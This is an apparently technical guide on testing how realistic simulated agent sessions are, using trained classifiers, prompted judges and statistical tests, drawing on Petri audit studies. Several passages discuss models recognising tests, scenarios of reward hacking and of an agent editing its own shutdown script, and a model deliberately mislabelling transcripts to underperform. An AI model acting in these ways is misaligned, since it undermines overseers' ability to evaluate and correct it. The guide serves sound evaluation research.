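Suppose a tester trains a classifier and then tests it on 1,000 new real trajectories and 1,000 new simulated ones, all from the same coding agent on the same tasks. The classifier labels 1,900 of the 2,000 correctly, an accuracy of 95%, so the simulator appears to be very unrealistic.

The tester then finds that the classifier relies on the timestamps. The company's logging software adds a time to each tool response when it saves the session. It writes milliseconds for 900 of the real trajectories and whole seconds for the other 100, which came from an older version. The simulation's logger always writes whole seconds. The rule "milliseconds mean real" therefore classifies 900 real and all 1,000 simulated trajectories correctly, which accounts for the 95%.

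The tester rounds every timestamp to the second, leaves the simulator's responses unchanged, and retrains the classifier. It now classifies 1,030 of the same 2,000 trajectories correctly, or 51.5%, which is within the range that guessing would produce.

*SIMEVAL-IR*'s rule would not have caught this. Every trajectory has a timestamp field, so a classifier trained only on which fields are present scores 0.50. Shuffling the labels also gives about 0.50, so the 95% would pass the rule as a genuine difference. To find leaks in the values as well as the fields, the tester could train another classifier on all the data that the logger adds and the agent doesn't read. In this example, that classifier would also reach 95%.

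### Removing too much

Rounding these timestamps was right because the agent never saw them. The logger added them after the tool had responded, so they could not have influenced the agent or helped it detect that the tools were simulated.

But suppose another simulator ends every test run with a duration in whole seconds, such as "finished in 12 s", where the real test program prints "finished in 12.84 s". This text is part of the tool response, so the agent can see it. If the tester's cleaning script rounds every number in the file, the classifier's accuracy might fall from 80% to 52%, and the simulator would pass because the script had removed the flaw. A model looking for signs that it is being tested could still use that flaw, as the classifier did before the rounding.

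Failed tool calls are a more serious case, since they often lead agents to misbehave. A script that treats time-outs and refused connections as corrupt records would delete them from the real data and make a simulator whose tools never fail look accurate. Cutting all tool responses to the same length can also hide that real logs run to thousands of lines and the simulator's to forty.

Selecting sessions to match their lengths carries a similar risk. If simulated sessions are shorter because nothing goes wrong in them, a tester who keeps only the longest ones will compare the real data with the simulator's least typical output.

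The safest way to avoid both errors is to record the text that the model received, at the same point for both datasets. Souly and colleagues reconstructed their real sessions from requests to the model, which contain the system prompt, the messages and the tool responses as the agent read them. If the harness shortened a long response before passing it on, the shortened version is the one to compare. A tester who records simulated sessions at the same point has much less formatting to reconcile and can leave any remaining differences alone.

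## Choosing a discriminator and checking that it works

Even when the environment is the only difference between the two datasets, the score depends on the discriminator. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, showed the same simulated sessions to two judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook them for real ones in 28% to 45% of pairs, depending on the scenario, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 4.4% to 7%. A tester who had used only Sonnet would have thought the simulation fairly realistic. Testers therefore have to find out how good the discriminator is before they believe a high win rate.

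### What each type can detect

The simplest discriminators work from a short list of measurements. For their random forest, Kantharuban and Mueller took 19 features from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated customers. One feature measures how often the user abruptly switches approach, with phrases such as "on second thought" or "scratch that". A forest can handle conversations of any length and needs little data. Kantharuban and Mueller used 483 human conversations. A forest also shows which features best separate real users from simulated ones, so the developer learns what to fix.

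A feature classifier misses anything its features leave out, such as an order number that changes halfway through a conversation. The results for UserLM, a model trained to write like a user, suggest how much it can miss. Kantharuban and Mueller's forest gave UserLM's conversations an average probability of 0.56 of being human. But when a prompted judge read the text, the win rate differed from chance by 0.41, out of a maximum possible difference of 0.5.

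The researchers also trained the forest on only the benchmark's standard simulator and didn't retrain it for the others. Another simulator could therefore score well because it lacked the standard one's patterns, even if it had odd patterns of its own. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instead trained a separate forest for every combination of subject area and simulator model.

A text classifier works from the words themselves. Across the 595 simulations in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, the BERT classifier's average accuracy was 96.4%. On threads by Qwen2.5, an open model, its accuracy was 99.99%. Accuracy was still 95.3% after the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on real posts, although people in an earlier study could hardly tell the output of similarly trained models from human writing.

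This sensitivity requires a lot of data, in this case 200,000 training threads. BERT models also usually accept at most 512 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred words. That is enough for many social-media threads, but a coding agent's session can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A tester could split the session into pieces and classify each one, but the classifier would then miss contradictions between pieces, such as a file whose contents conflict with an edit made an hour earlier.

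A prompted judge that reads a whole transcript can catch that contradiction, and it needs no training data. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues ask the judge up to five binary questions about a transcript and use the share of "evaluation" answers as the score. The answers depend heavily on the question. In their tests, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from.

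Such a judge lacks information about how often things happen. Suppose 20% of real sessions contain a failed tool call and no simulated session does. A classifier trained on enough sessions could learn to label every session with a failure real and every other session simulated. It would correctly label 20% of the real sessions and all the simulated ones, an accuracy of 60%. A prompted judge that reads one session without a failure has no basis for calling it simulated, since most real sessions have no failures either.

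If the judge sees a real transcript next to the simulated one, it can compare the two and doesn't have to decide how realistic a transcript must be to pass. The judge's context (the text it can take in at once) must then hold two sessions. The real sessions also have to resemble the simulated ones, or the judge will choose by topic. A tester can also ask the judge to find one simulated transcript among many real ones. With ten transcripts in total, guessing succeeds 10% of the time, but the judge's context must hold all ten.

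| Discriminator | Good at detecting | Likely to miss | Labelled sessions needed | Text it takes in at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on features | habits and rates that the features measure | everything else | hundreds | a list of numbers |
| Text classifier | faint regularities in wording and format | contradictions between distant parts of a session | thousands or more | a few hundred words with BERT |
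| Judge with one transcript | implausible or contradictory content | rates across many sessions | none for training, some real ones to measure false alarms | one session |
| Judge with a pair | which of two sessions looks less natural | rates across many sessions | a few dozen well-matched real ones | two sessions |
| Judge with one among many | how one session differs from the rest | realism, if the real sessions are all alike | a large, varied set of real ones | ten sessions or more |

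### Anthropic's study of coding audits

Kissane and colleagues tried all three kinds of prompted judge and chose the one that compares pairs. They were studying Petri audits, which have been part of Anthropic's alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to the company's *Donating open source Petri*. The auditor normally has to make up the system prompt, tool definitions and code, and the researchers wanted to know whether using real ones would make the audits harder to recognise.

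The researchers wrote five scenarios about reward hacking. In each, the user asks a coding agent to fix a bug without touching the tests, but one test is impossible to pass, so the agent can succeed only by cheating. For each version of the auditor, they ran ten audits per scenario, 50 in total, with at most 60 turns each. Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and the agent.

The judge was also Sonnet 4.5, but with extended reasoning. It was told in its prompt that one transcript came from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user, and it had to rank them by realism. The judge compared each audit with 25 real transcripts, chosen at random from the first author's use of Claude Code, for a total of 1,250 comparisons per version of the auditor.

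With the standard auditor, the audits won 4.6% of the comparisons. The win rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor a directory of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and tools for searching and copying them. For the plotting library scenario, the directory contained a real bug from Matplotlib. Prompts and tool definitions alone also raised the win rate substantially, and codebases less closely related to the scenarios worked almost as well as the matching ones.

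To see what had changed, the researchers ran audits on a separate, more open-ended reward-hacking scenario. Another model classified the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified an audit. With real resources, the judge cited an audit being "too clean" much less often, and it cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had trouble keeping track of a larger codebase. Running the commands in a container, as OpenAI did, would address the inconsistency.

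The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. With the older Sonnet 3.7, which is known for cheating, the rate rose slightly, but with wide error bars. This is only weak evidence that realism has no effect on behaviour, since the judge still recognised two out of three audits. As Kissane and colleagues note, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

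Real resources also made audits of three ordinary programming tasks more realistic, for both weaker and stronger auditors. They didn't help in chats designed to test whether a model flatters the user, where there is no code and the user's message matters most. The companion post *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes generators whose prompts were hard to distinguish from real WildChat messages, but giving the auditor access to one did not make audits more realistic. A component can therefore pass its own discriminator test without making the whole trajectory harder to distinguish from a real one.

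The hardest case was a shutdown scenario. An agent with administrator rights works through a queue of small tasks until it receives an alert that a new model will replace it. The agent can edit the script that will shut it down. For this test, Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4 as the agent and compared the audits with a mixed set of ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations involving misuse or harmful requests, and ten WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

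The shutdown audits won almost none of their comparisons, even with real resources. The researchers then rewrote the scenario so that the alert interrupted a long machine-learning project on which the agent had already made progress. That raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real resources raised it only to 19.3%. The judge seems to have recognised the audits more by their scenario than by their environment, so better simulated tools could not have helped much.

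### Why the study used pairs

Kissane and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). It sometimes confidently rated real Claude Code sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, so they were of little use for measuring small improvements, while win rates varied more smoothly.

The researchers dropped the one-among-many test for two reasons. Agents' transcripts are long, and a judge reading many of them often ran into its context limit or the developer's usage limits. The judge could also identify the audit just by finding the transcript that stood out from the others. In a test with WildChat conversations, which are mostly short, it mentioned that the audit was much longer than the rest. The researchers doubted that it generally associated tests with length.

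Whether this counts as cheating depends on the real transcripts. If they represent real use well, an audit that stands out from them is unrealistic in at least that respect, and a trained classifier would use the same clue. But if they come from a narrow sample, the judge has learned only what the transcripts in that sample have in common. Showing the judge pairs makes these shared features harder to learn, because each pair contains only one real transcript.

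Menon's results complicate the case for pairwise comparison. Menon also had both judges rate each transcript separately, then compared the average ratings. No simulated transcript had a higher average than any real one, so the simulated transcripts had a win rate of 0% under separate ratings. In pairwise comparisons, the same Sonnet 4.5 judge chose the simulated transcript 28% to 45% of the time. For Sonnet at least, the pairwise test greatly underestimated how well the judge could tell simulated transcripts from real ones.

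A judge can raise false alarms by calling every session a test and still rate the real ones higher. A tester who uses single ratings should therefore report AUROC rather than accuracy at a fixed threshold. Single ratings also take less work, since rating 50 audits and 25 real sessions once each takes 75 readings, while comparing every audit with every real session takes 1,250 comparisons of two transcripts. A tester can run both and should take the more accurate result seriously, because the aim is to find any detectable difference.

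The choice of judge matters at least as much as the format. Kissane and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek v3.2 and found that their ability to detect audits differed greatly. Menon also generated some audits using Kissane and colleagues' method of supplying real resources, and had Opus 4.5 judge them in a pilot of 50 comparisons. Opus never mistook an audit for a real session. Menon's audits were about shutdown and tampering with oversight, so this 0% isn't directly comparable with Sonnet's 32.8%, but it suggests that a stronger judge would have caught many of the audits that fooled Sonnet.

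### Comparing real sessions with real sessions

A judge with a fixed idea of what tests look like can reach a high accuracy without examining the environment. A tester can check for this by giving the judge pairs in which both transcripts are real. The average win rate over all such pairs has to be 50%, because one transcript in each pair wins and the other loses. The tester therefore needs to look at the win rate for each kind of real session separately, which should also be close to 50%.

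Kissane and colleagues ran this check on their 30 mixed transcripts, and Sonnet 4.5 failed it. All the transcripts came from real use, but harmful conversations had the lowest win rates, Claude Code sessions had the highest, and conversations with vulnerable users were in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so the bias comes at least partly from the judge.

With a judge like this, 50% is the wrong target for a harmful scenario. Suppose a real harmful conversation beats 5 of 10 other harmful conversations, 3 of 10 conversations with vulnerable users and 1 of 10 coding sessions. It wins 9 of 30 comparisons, or 30%. A perfect simulation of that conversation would also win 30%, so the 19.3% in the shutdown scenario might be a smaller failure than it appears.

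*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* applies this correction. Each of its audits continues a real session, and the judge compares both the audit and that source session with the same 30 other real sessions. Ten of the 30 contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify an audit by misbehaviour alone. If the source session wins 35% of its comparisons and the audit wins 33%, the simulated continuation has reduced realism very little, even though both figures are well below 50%.

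Comparing pairs of real transcripts also shows whether their order affects the judge's choice. Menon found that both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the simulated transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5.

Menon recommends putting the simulated transcript first in half the pairs and second in the other half. This is necessary, but it doesn't restore the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in 40% of pairs, and in the other 60% mistakes the simulation for the real session one time in ten. The simulation's win rate is 46% when it always comes second, 6% when it always comes first, and 26% when the order is balanced. In the pairs where the judge considered the content, the win rate is only 10%. If the judge always picked the second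 transcript, every simulator would score 50% with balanced order, which is the ideal result.

The tester should show each pair in both orders, as Kantharuban and Mueller do, and report how often the judge's choice changes with the order alongside the win rate. Averaging the two orders still pulls the win rate towards 50%.

For a trained classifier, the equivalent check is to train it to separate two groups of real sessions, such as those from March and those from April. If it reaches 60% accuracy on new sessions, month-to-month variation in real data is enough to produce that accuracy. An accuracy of 60% on real against simulated sessions would then be weak evidence of a flaw in the simulator.

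### Planting defects

Comparing real sessions with each other shows whether a discriminator finds differences where there are none that matter. A discriminator can also miss real differences, which is more dangerous because it makes the simulator look more realistic than it is. Evaluators can test for this by adding a known defect to some transcripts and checking whether the discriminator catches it.

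*The Silicon Society Cookbook* reports the accidental discovery of a defect of this kind. In some simulations, the models could see their own answers to a survey, and they then wrote about the survey topic in nearly every message. The classifier's accuracy was 98.4% in those simulations and 94.3% in the others. Kantharuban and Mueller deliberately tested two of their other measures, which compare a simulated user with one particular real user, by swapping the simulated users' personalities. One measure fell from 0.38 to 0.21 and the other from 0.27 to 0.20, which shows that both respond to the match they are supposed to measure.

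For a tool simulator, it is best to start from real recordings and change only one thing, so that the defect is the only difference between the two sets. For example, the tester could take a session in which a coding agent edits a file and then rereads it, and replace the result of that last read with the old version of the file. The altered response should be the last one in the transcript. Otherwise, the agent's next message will refer to an edit that is no longer visible, and the judge may notice the agent's strange reaction instead of the defect.

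The size of the defect determines what score to expect. If a share *s* of the altered set contains the defect, and the discriminator catches a share *c* of those cases and guesses on all other pairs, then

accuracy = 50% + (*s* × *c*)/2.

| Share of transcripts with the defect | Accuracy if it catches every case | Accuracy if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 65% |
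| 10% | 55% | 53% |

The bottom row shows why a tester should try several sizes. If only one session in ten contains a contradiction, a discriminator that catches 60% of contradictions has an accuracy of 53%, and distinguishing that from guessing takes more than 1,000 independent pairs. If the same discriminator scores 53% on the actual simulator, the tester can't conclude that contradictions are rarer than one in ten.

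The tester should plant defects that would affect the simulator's intended use. If the simulator is used to forecast misbehaviour, missing tool failures matter more than a wrong date format, so one planted set should contain sessions with fewer tool failures than usual. A prompted judge will probably miss this, for the reason given earlier, and if it does, the tester should add a trained classifier. Catching the planted defects doesn't show that a discriminator would catch others, but the tester should not certify the simulator with a discriminator that misses the planted ones.

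### Checking that accuracy has stopped rising

A discriminator can pass both checks and still be far from the best one available. If it is a trained classifier, the tester can check whether more data would improve it by training it on larger and larger shares of the existing data. Suppose its accuracy on new sessions is 52% after 1,000 training sessions, 55% after 2,000 and 59% after 4,000. The classifier is still improving, so 59% is a lower limit on how well the two sets can be told apart. If accuracy had stayed at 52%, more data of the same kind would probably not help, though a different type of classifier still might.

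A judge's accuracy depends partly on its prompt. *EvalDetectBench* has a pool of 20 questions. For each judge, Li and colleagues tried every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts, then tested the best one on other transcripts. Accuracy levelled off at around five to seven questions. Choosing the questions separately for each judge mattered more than asking more of them. A fixed set that earlier researchers had picked for GPT-4.1 lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 for some newer models, though for GPT-5.4 it worked about as well as a tailored set.

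A prompt that suits one judge may make another look weaker than it is. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Kissane and colleagues' prompt, which was developed with Claude models, for judges from three companies, so their win rates for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could be somewhat too high. OpenAI avoided part of the problem by having agents improve the judge's prompt along with the simulator's.

Accuracy still appears to rise with stronger models. In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers was that developer's best judge. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89 among Anthropic's models, from 0.78 to 0.83 among OpenAI's and from 0.76 to 0.87 among Google's. A win rate from a prompted judge is therefore meaningful only if the judge is named, and the test needs repeating when a stronger model comes out.

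### Using the model under test as the judge

Ahlqvist and colleagues had each model judge audits in which it had also been the agent under test. In standard Petri audits, the simulated transcript's win rate was 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% with Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. The differences may therefore partly reflect how the models behaved as agents.

Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the result as close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness. A model that is asked directly and shown a real session for comparison should recognize a test at least as well as it would unprompted in the middle of a task. The suspicions a model voices on its own give a lower limit, because it may suspect a test without mentioning it.

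The upper limit holds only if the model answers as well as it can. Li and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether models answer these questions honestly. A model could deliberately mislabel transcripts to make its developers trust a simulation, and if it did so half the time, its results would look the same as those of a model that couldn't tell real transcripts from simulated ones. Planted defects offer a partial check, because if a capable model misses blatant defects that weaker models catch, the tester should suspect that it is deliberately underperforming.

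The evidence so far suggests that models are only slightly biased when they judge their own transcripts, even though a model might, for example, think it would never act that way in real use. Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits with Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and ten with DeepSeek v3.2, then had both models judge all of them. Neither model judged its own transcripts notably differently from the other's. In *EvalDetectBench*, judges gave real sessions from their own developer's models an average evaluation score of 0.498, compared with 0.521 for other developers' models.

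A judge weaker than the model under test is a much bigger problem, because its mistakes are weak evidence of what the stronger model can detect. If Menon had used only Sonnet 4.5 to test whether those simulated sessions would fool Opus 4.5, the result would have been too optimistic by a factor of about six. When a developer can't use the new model as the judge, a trained classifier can serve as a second opinion, and it won't deliberately hide what it detects.

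A judge stronger than the model under test gives a conservative measure of realism. It may catch simulations that the weaker model would have accepted, so a low win rate for the simulation doesn't prove that the weaker model would notice it.

To forecast misbehaviour, the developer needs the most accurate discriminator available, whatever its type. The model's own ability to tell simulated sessions from real ones is the wrong standard, because a simulation that leaves out tool failures can distort the forecast even if the agent notices nothing. One way to find the best discriminator is to compare several classifiers and judges on one part of the data, choose the most accurate, and report its accuracy on sessions not used to choose it.

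## Computing the score and its margin of error

If a discriminator labels 53% of unseen trajectories correctly, the score may reflect a flaw in the simulator or just chance. To judge which, the tester has to calculate how often random guessing would score at least 53%, which depends on how many trajectories the discriminator labelled.

### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab set out the test for a trained classifier in five steps. With 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated trajectories, the tester would:

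1. label each real trajectory 0 and each simulated one 1;
2. shuffle the 2,000 trajectories and split them into a training set and a test set, for example of 1,000 each;
3. train the classifier on the training set to predict the label;
4. have the classifier label the test set, and compute the share it gets right;
5. compare that share with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible score under guessing.

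Guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* test trajectories, or 1.6 percentage points in this example. Suppose the classifier gets 530 of 1,000 right. Guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time, and this 3% is the p-value. It is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester concludes that the two sets differ. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, warn against confusing the accuracy with the p-value. An accuracy of 53% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but guessing would almost never reach it on 10,000 test trajectories.

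If a real and a simulated trajectory share a prefix, both should go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the classifier could memorise the prefix from the real trajectory during training, then label the simulated trajectory real because it has the same prefix. This would lower the classifier's accuracy and make the simulator look more realistic than it is.

The test can also miss a difference that exists. Its power is the probability of detecting one, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate as

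power = Φ((ε√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where 50% + ε is the classifier's true accuracy and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% threshold. With 1,000 test trajectories and a true accuracy of 53%, the power is 60%. The tester could instead train on 1,800 trajectories and test on 200. Even if the extra training raised the true accuracy to 55%, the power would fall to 41%, because 200 trajectories are too few to tell 55% from guessing reliably.

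Holding out data for testing therefore makes the test less sensitive. Grosso and colleagues, who work on particle physics, developed a test that trains and evaluates on the same data. When they modified it to hold out half of the observed data, it lost about as much sensitivity as if they had thrown that half away. But the original method has to retrain the model on many artificial datasets that contain no difference, to find out what score overfitting alone produces. That may take too much compute with a large text classifier.

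Real trajectories are often scarcer than simulated ones, and a tester can use the extra simulated ones. With five times as many simulated trajectories as real ones, a classifier could get 83% right by calling everything simulated, so the tester should calculate the classifier's accuracy on each set separately and average the two. Grosso and colleagues found that enlarging one of the two sets improved the test, but that increasing the ratio beyond about five helped little.

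### What changes with a prompted judge

A prompted judge needs no training set, so every trajectory can go into the test. But if someone has tuned the prompt, the trajectories used for tuning can't also be used to compute the score. If a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 pairs, and the judge guesses independently at random with each prompt, the best prompt will typically score about 59%.

Judges can favour one position, so the tester must also randomise the order within each pair, for example by tossing a coin. If the tester shows each pair in both orders, the two answers count as one observation because they concern the same pair.

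### How many pairs

For a score *p* on *n* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 50%, this gives:

| Independent pairs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 2,401 | ±2.0 points |
| 9,604 | ±1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The margin is somewhat smaller for scores far from 50%. An accuracy of 88.4% on 100 pairs has a margin of 6.3 points.

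The formula is unreliable when the score is close to 0% or 100%. In Menon's pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 never mistook an audit for a real session in 50 comparisons, and the formula would give that 0% a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works near the extremes, runs from 0% to about 7% if the 50 comparisons were independent.

### Turns, sessions and training runs

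These margins are valid only if each pair provides new information. Turns from one session don't, because they share a user, a codebase and often the same flaw. If the simulator invents a log format in the third turn and keeps using it, a judge that notices will get all the later turns right, and one that doesn't will probably keep missing it.

Suppose a tester takes 24 turns from each of 100 sessions and has 2,400 judgments. If they were independent, the margin would be ±2 points. If the judge were always right or always wrong throughout a session, there would be only 100 independent results and the margin would be ±9.8. In between, the effective number of judgments is

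*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the total, *m* is the number per session and ρ is the correlation between judgments in the same session. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces the 2,400 to about 430 and widens the margin to ±4.7.

The same problem affects some published results. *SWE-Together* reports 312 human judgments of 156 pairs, with an interval of about ±5.5 points, which is close to what the formula gives for 312 independent judgments. If the annotators always agreed about a pair, the margin would be ±7.8 points. Kissane and colleagues made 1,250 comparisons for each version of the auditor but had only 50 audits. For their 32.8% win rate, the margin is ±2.6 points if the comparisons were independent and ±13 points if the verdict depended only on the audit.

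A tester can avoid estimating the correlation by using a clustered bootstrap, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for all its intervals. The tester draws whole sessions at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores is the interval. If the same real sessions appear in many pairs, the tester has to resample those too.

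With a trained classifier, the score also varies between training runs, because each run starts from different random values and may see the data in a different order. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the total variance of the accuracy into a part from the finite test set, which is at most 1/(4*n*), and a part from training. It reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs and analyses the test-set error separately.

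The score needs both enough test trajectories and enough training runs, because more of one doesn't make up for too few of the other. Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that a larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Training the classifier 20 times and scoring every run on the same 100 trajectories gives a precise average for those 100, but the margin of error for new trajectories remains close to ±10 points.

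### Getting more from the same data

Accuracy counts a trajectory the same whether the classifier calls it simulated with 51% or 99% confidence. AUROC also uses the ranking of the scores, so it can often detect a difference between real and simulated trajectories with less data. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width with slightly different centres, a test based on AUROC needs about two-thirds as many trajectories as one based on accuracy.

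Tests can also use the scores themselves instead of only counting correct labels. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, compared several tests on four problems, including telling real handwritten digits from generated ones. A test that counted correct labels detected the difference 55% of the time on average, while one that compared the average scores of the two sets detected it 66% of the time. Their own method, which learns how to measure the similarity between examples, reached 76%. On particle-physics data with 5,000 samples, however, counting correct labels detected the difference 59% of the time and comparing average scores only 45%.

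The tester can also measure how far the predicted probabilities lie from one half. *L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) describes a statistic that adds the average of (*d* − ½)² over one set to its average over the other, where *d* is the predicted probability. An ideal classifier would give 0 for identical sets, but a real one overfits and gives a higher value. The tester therefore needs a permutation test, which shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier and recalculates the statistic many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets that give a value at least as large as the original.

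Accuracy and AUROC are poor at detecting rare flaws, even glaring ones. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 test trajectories contain an error message that no real tool would print, and the classifier guesses on all the others. Catching all 10 adds 5 correct answers to the 1,000 expected from guessing, but luck moves the total by about 22 in either direction. Grosso and colleagues tested a similar case, with about ten unusual events among 2,000 ordinary ones. The accuracy test failed completely, while their test had good sensitivity because it gives more weight to the cases the classifier is most confident about. On one benchmark with much less data, however, accuracy and AUROC did better than their method.

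No statistic is best in every case, so the tester should choose one before seeing the results. Running five tests and reporting the smallest p-value would produce too many false alarms. Accuracy is still worth reporting alongside the chosen statistic because it is the easiest to interpret.

### Showing that a score is close enough to 50%

A developer usually hopes to find no difference, but an accuracy that is not significantly different from 50% doesn't establish that. If a judge is right in 25 of 40 pairs, the accuracy is 62.5%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%, yet the p-value is about 0.15, so the result isn't significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that with a small enough evaluation, no difference is detectable. A tester could therefore make a simulator pass by collecting less data.

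A classifier test can miss a real difference between two sets, and this has misled researchers before. One group collected CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs meant to match the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image recognition. They trained a classifier to separate the two sets and found no significant difference. Liu and colleagues tried again with about 1,000 test images from each set. Counting correct labels detected a difference in 45% of tests, and their own method detected one in 74%.

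Very large samples cause the opposite problem. An accuracy of 50.4% on 100,000 pairs differs significantly from 50%, though few developers would care about a gap that small.

An equivalence test deals with both problems by requiring evidence that the difference is small. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original. The tester first fixes a margin, for example ±5 points around 50%, and then tries to reject two claims: that the true accuracy is 55% or more, and that it is 45% or less. Knopov and Shvai show that if each one-sided test uses a 5% threshold, both claims are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.

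According to *Classification testing* (2026), the confidence interval can fit within the margin only if the standard error is smaller than the margin divided by 1.645. For a margin of 5 points, the standard error must be below 3.04 points, which requires at least 271 independent pairs even if the observed rate is exactly 50%. With only 271 pairs, almost any deviation from 50% would make the simulator fail, so a realistic plan needs more pairs.

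| Margin | Fewest pairs that can pass | Pairs for an 80% chance of passing if the true accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 68 | 215 |
| ±5 points | 271 | 857 |
| ±2 points | 1,691 | 5,353 |
| ±1 point | 6,764 | 21,410 |

If the true accuracy is 52%, an 80% chance of passing at ±5 points takes about 1,700 pairs.

The simulated users in *SWE-Together* had a win rate of 46%, which isn't significantly different from 50% but doesn't show equivalence within 5 points either. Even if all 312 judgments were independent, the 90% interval would run from about 41% to 51%, which extends below the 45% limit. Williams and colleagues don't give the number of pairs behind OpenAI's 49.5%, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the equivalence test on it.

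For trained classifiers, variation between runs can limit the precision of the score. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods whose average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. With only two runs per method, the comparison had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01. Even if the methods were truly equal, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method.

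The margin should be set independently of the result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), a study of what simple classifiers can extract from a model's internal states, sets its margin at twice a tolerance that the researchers had measured. For simulators, one guide is how much real data varies. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish road-test recordings from different weeks, with the same driving software in the same region, and its accuracy averaged 53.4%. If real coding sessions vary as much from week to week, a margin of ±1 point would require the simulator to be closer to the real data than one week of real data is to the next.

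*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the smallest margin that the data would support, rather than choosing one. For a win rate, this is the rate's distance from 50% plus 1.645 standard errors. For *SWE-Together*, it is 4 + 4.6, or 8.6 points. Readers can compare that number with the margin they consider acceptable for their purpose.

### Averages that cancel out

An overall score of 50% can hide large differences between types of task, even when its margin of error is small. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs, half from tasks that involve only local code and half from tasks that use web services. The judge picks the simulated trajectory as the real one in 90% of the local pairs, perhaps because its output is tidier than a real terminal's and the judge mistakes tidiness for realism. The judge picks the simulated trajectory in only 10% of the web pairs, because the simulator invents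 implausible pages.

| Tasks | Pairs | Simulated trajectory wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local code | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Web services | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |

The 90% interval for the judge's overall accuracy is about 47.4% to 52.6%, so the simulator passes an equivalence test at ±5 points. But the judge is usually right on web services and usually wrong on local code. Anyone who knew this could reverse only its answers on local code and be right 90% of the time.

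This is mainly a risk with prompted judges. A flexible classifier trained on both kinds of task could learn to detect simulations by their tidy output in one and by their implausible pages in the other. Forecasts can have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues note that errors from the simulated environment and from outdated prefixes can partly cancel.

The remedy is to report the win rate for each type of task, with its own margin. With too many groups, the margins become too wide to be useful. Dividing 1,000 pairs into 20 groups leaves 50 in each, with a margin of about ±14 points. On average, one of the 20 win rates would also fall outside its 95% range by chance. It is better to choose a few groups in advance, such as sessions with and without failed tool calls.

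If the tester doesn't know which groups matter, a trained classifier can help find them. Lu and colleagues average the classifier's predicted probability over each recording and the recordings most similar to it, then flag the sets of recordings whose average is far from one half. In their week-to-week comparison, this method identified more frequent U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road.

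### Win rates above 50%

A judge that swaps the labels has still told the two sets apart, so a win rate of 70% is not a sign of extreme realism. In their comparison of tests, Liu and colleagues show that the accuracy test amounts to measuring the win rate's absolute distance from 50%, which is the same at 70% as at 30%.

The p-value for a prompted judge should be two-sided, counting scores far below 50% as well as scores far above it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use a one-sided p-value, which suits a trained classifier because training teaches it which label is which. If a trained classifier scores well below 50% on the test set, the most likely explanation is an error in the data, such as swapped labels or prefixes shared between the training and test sets.

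## What accuracy near chance does and does not establish

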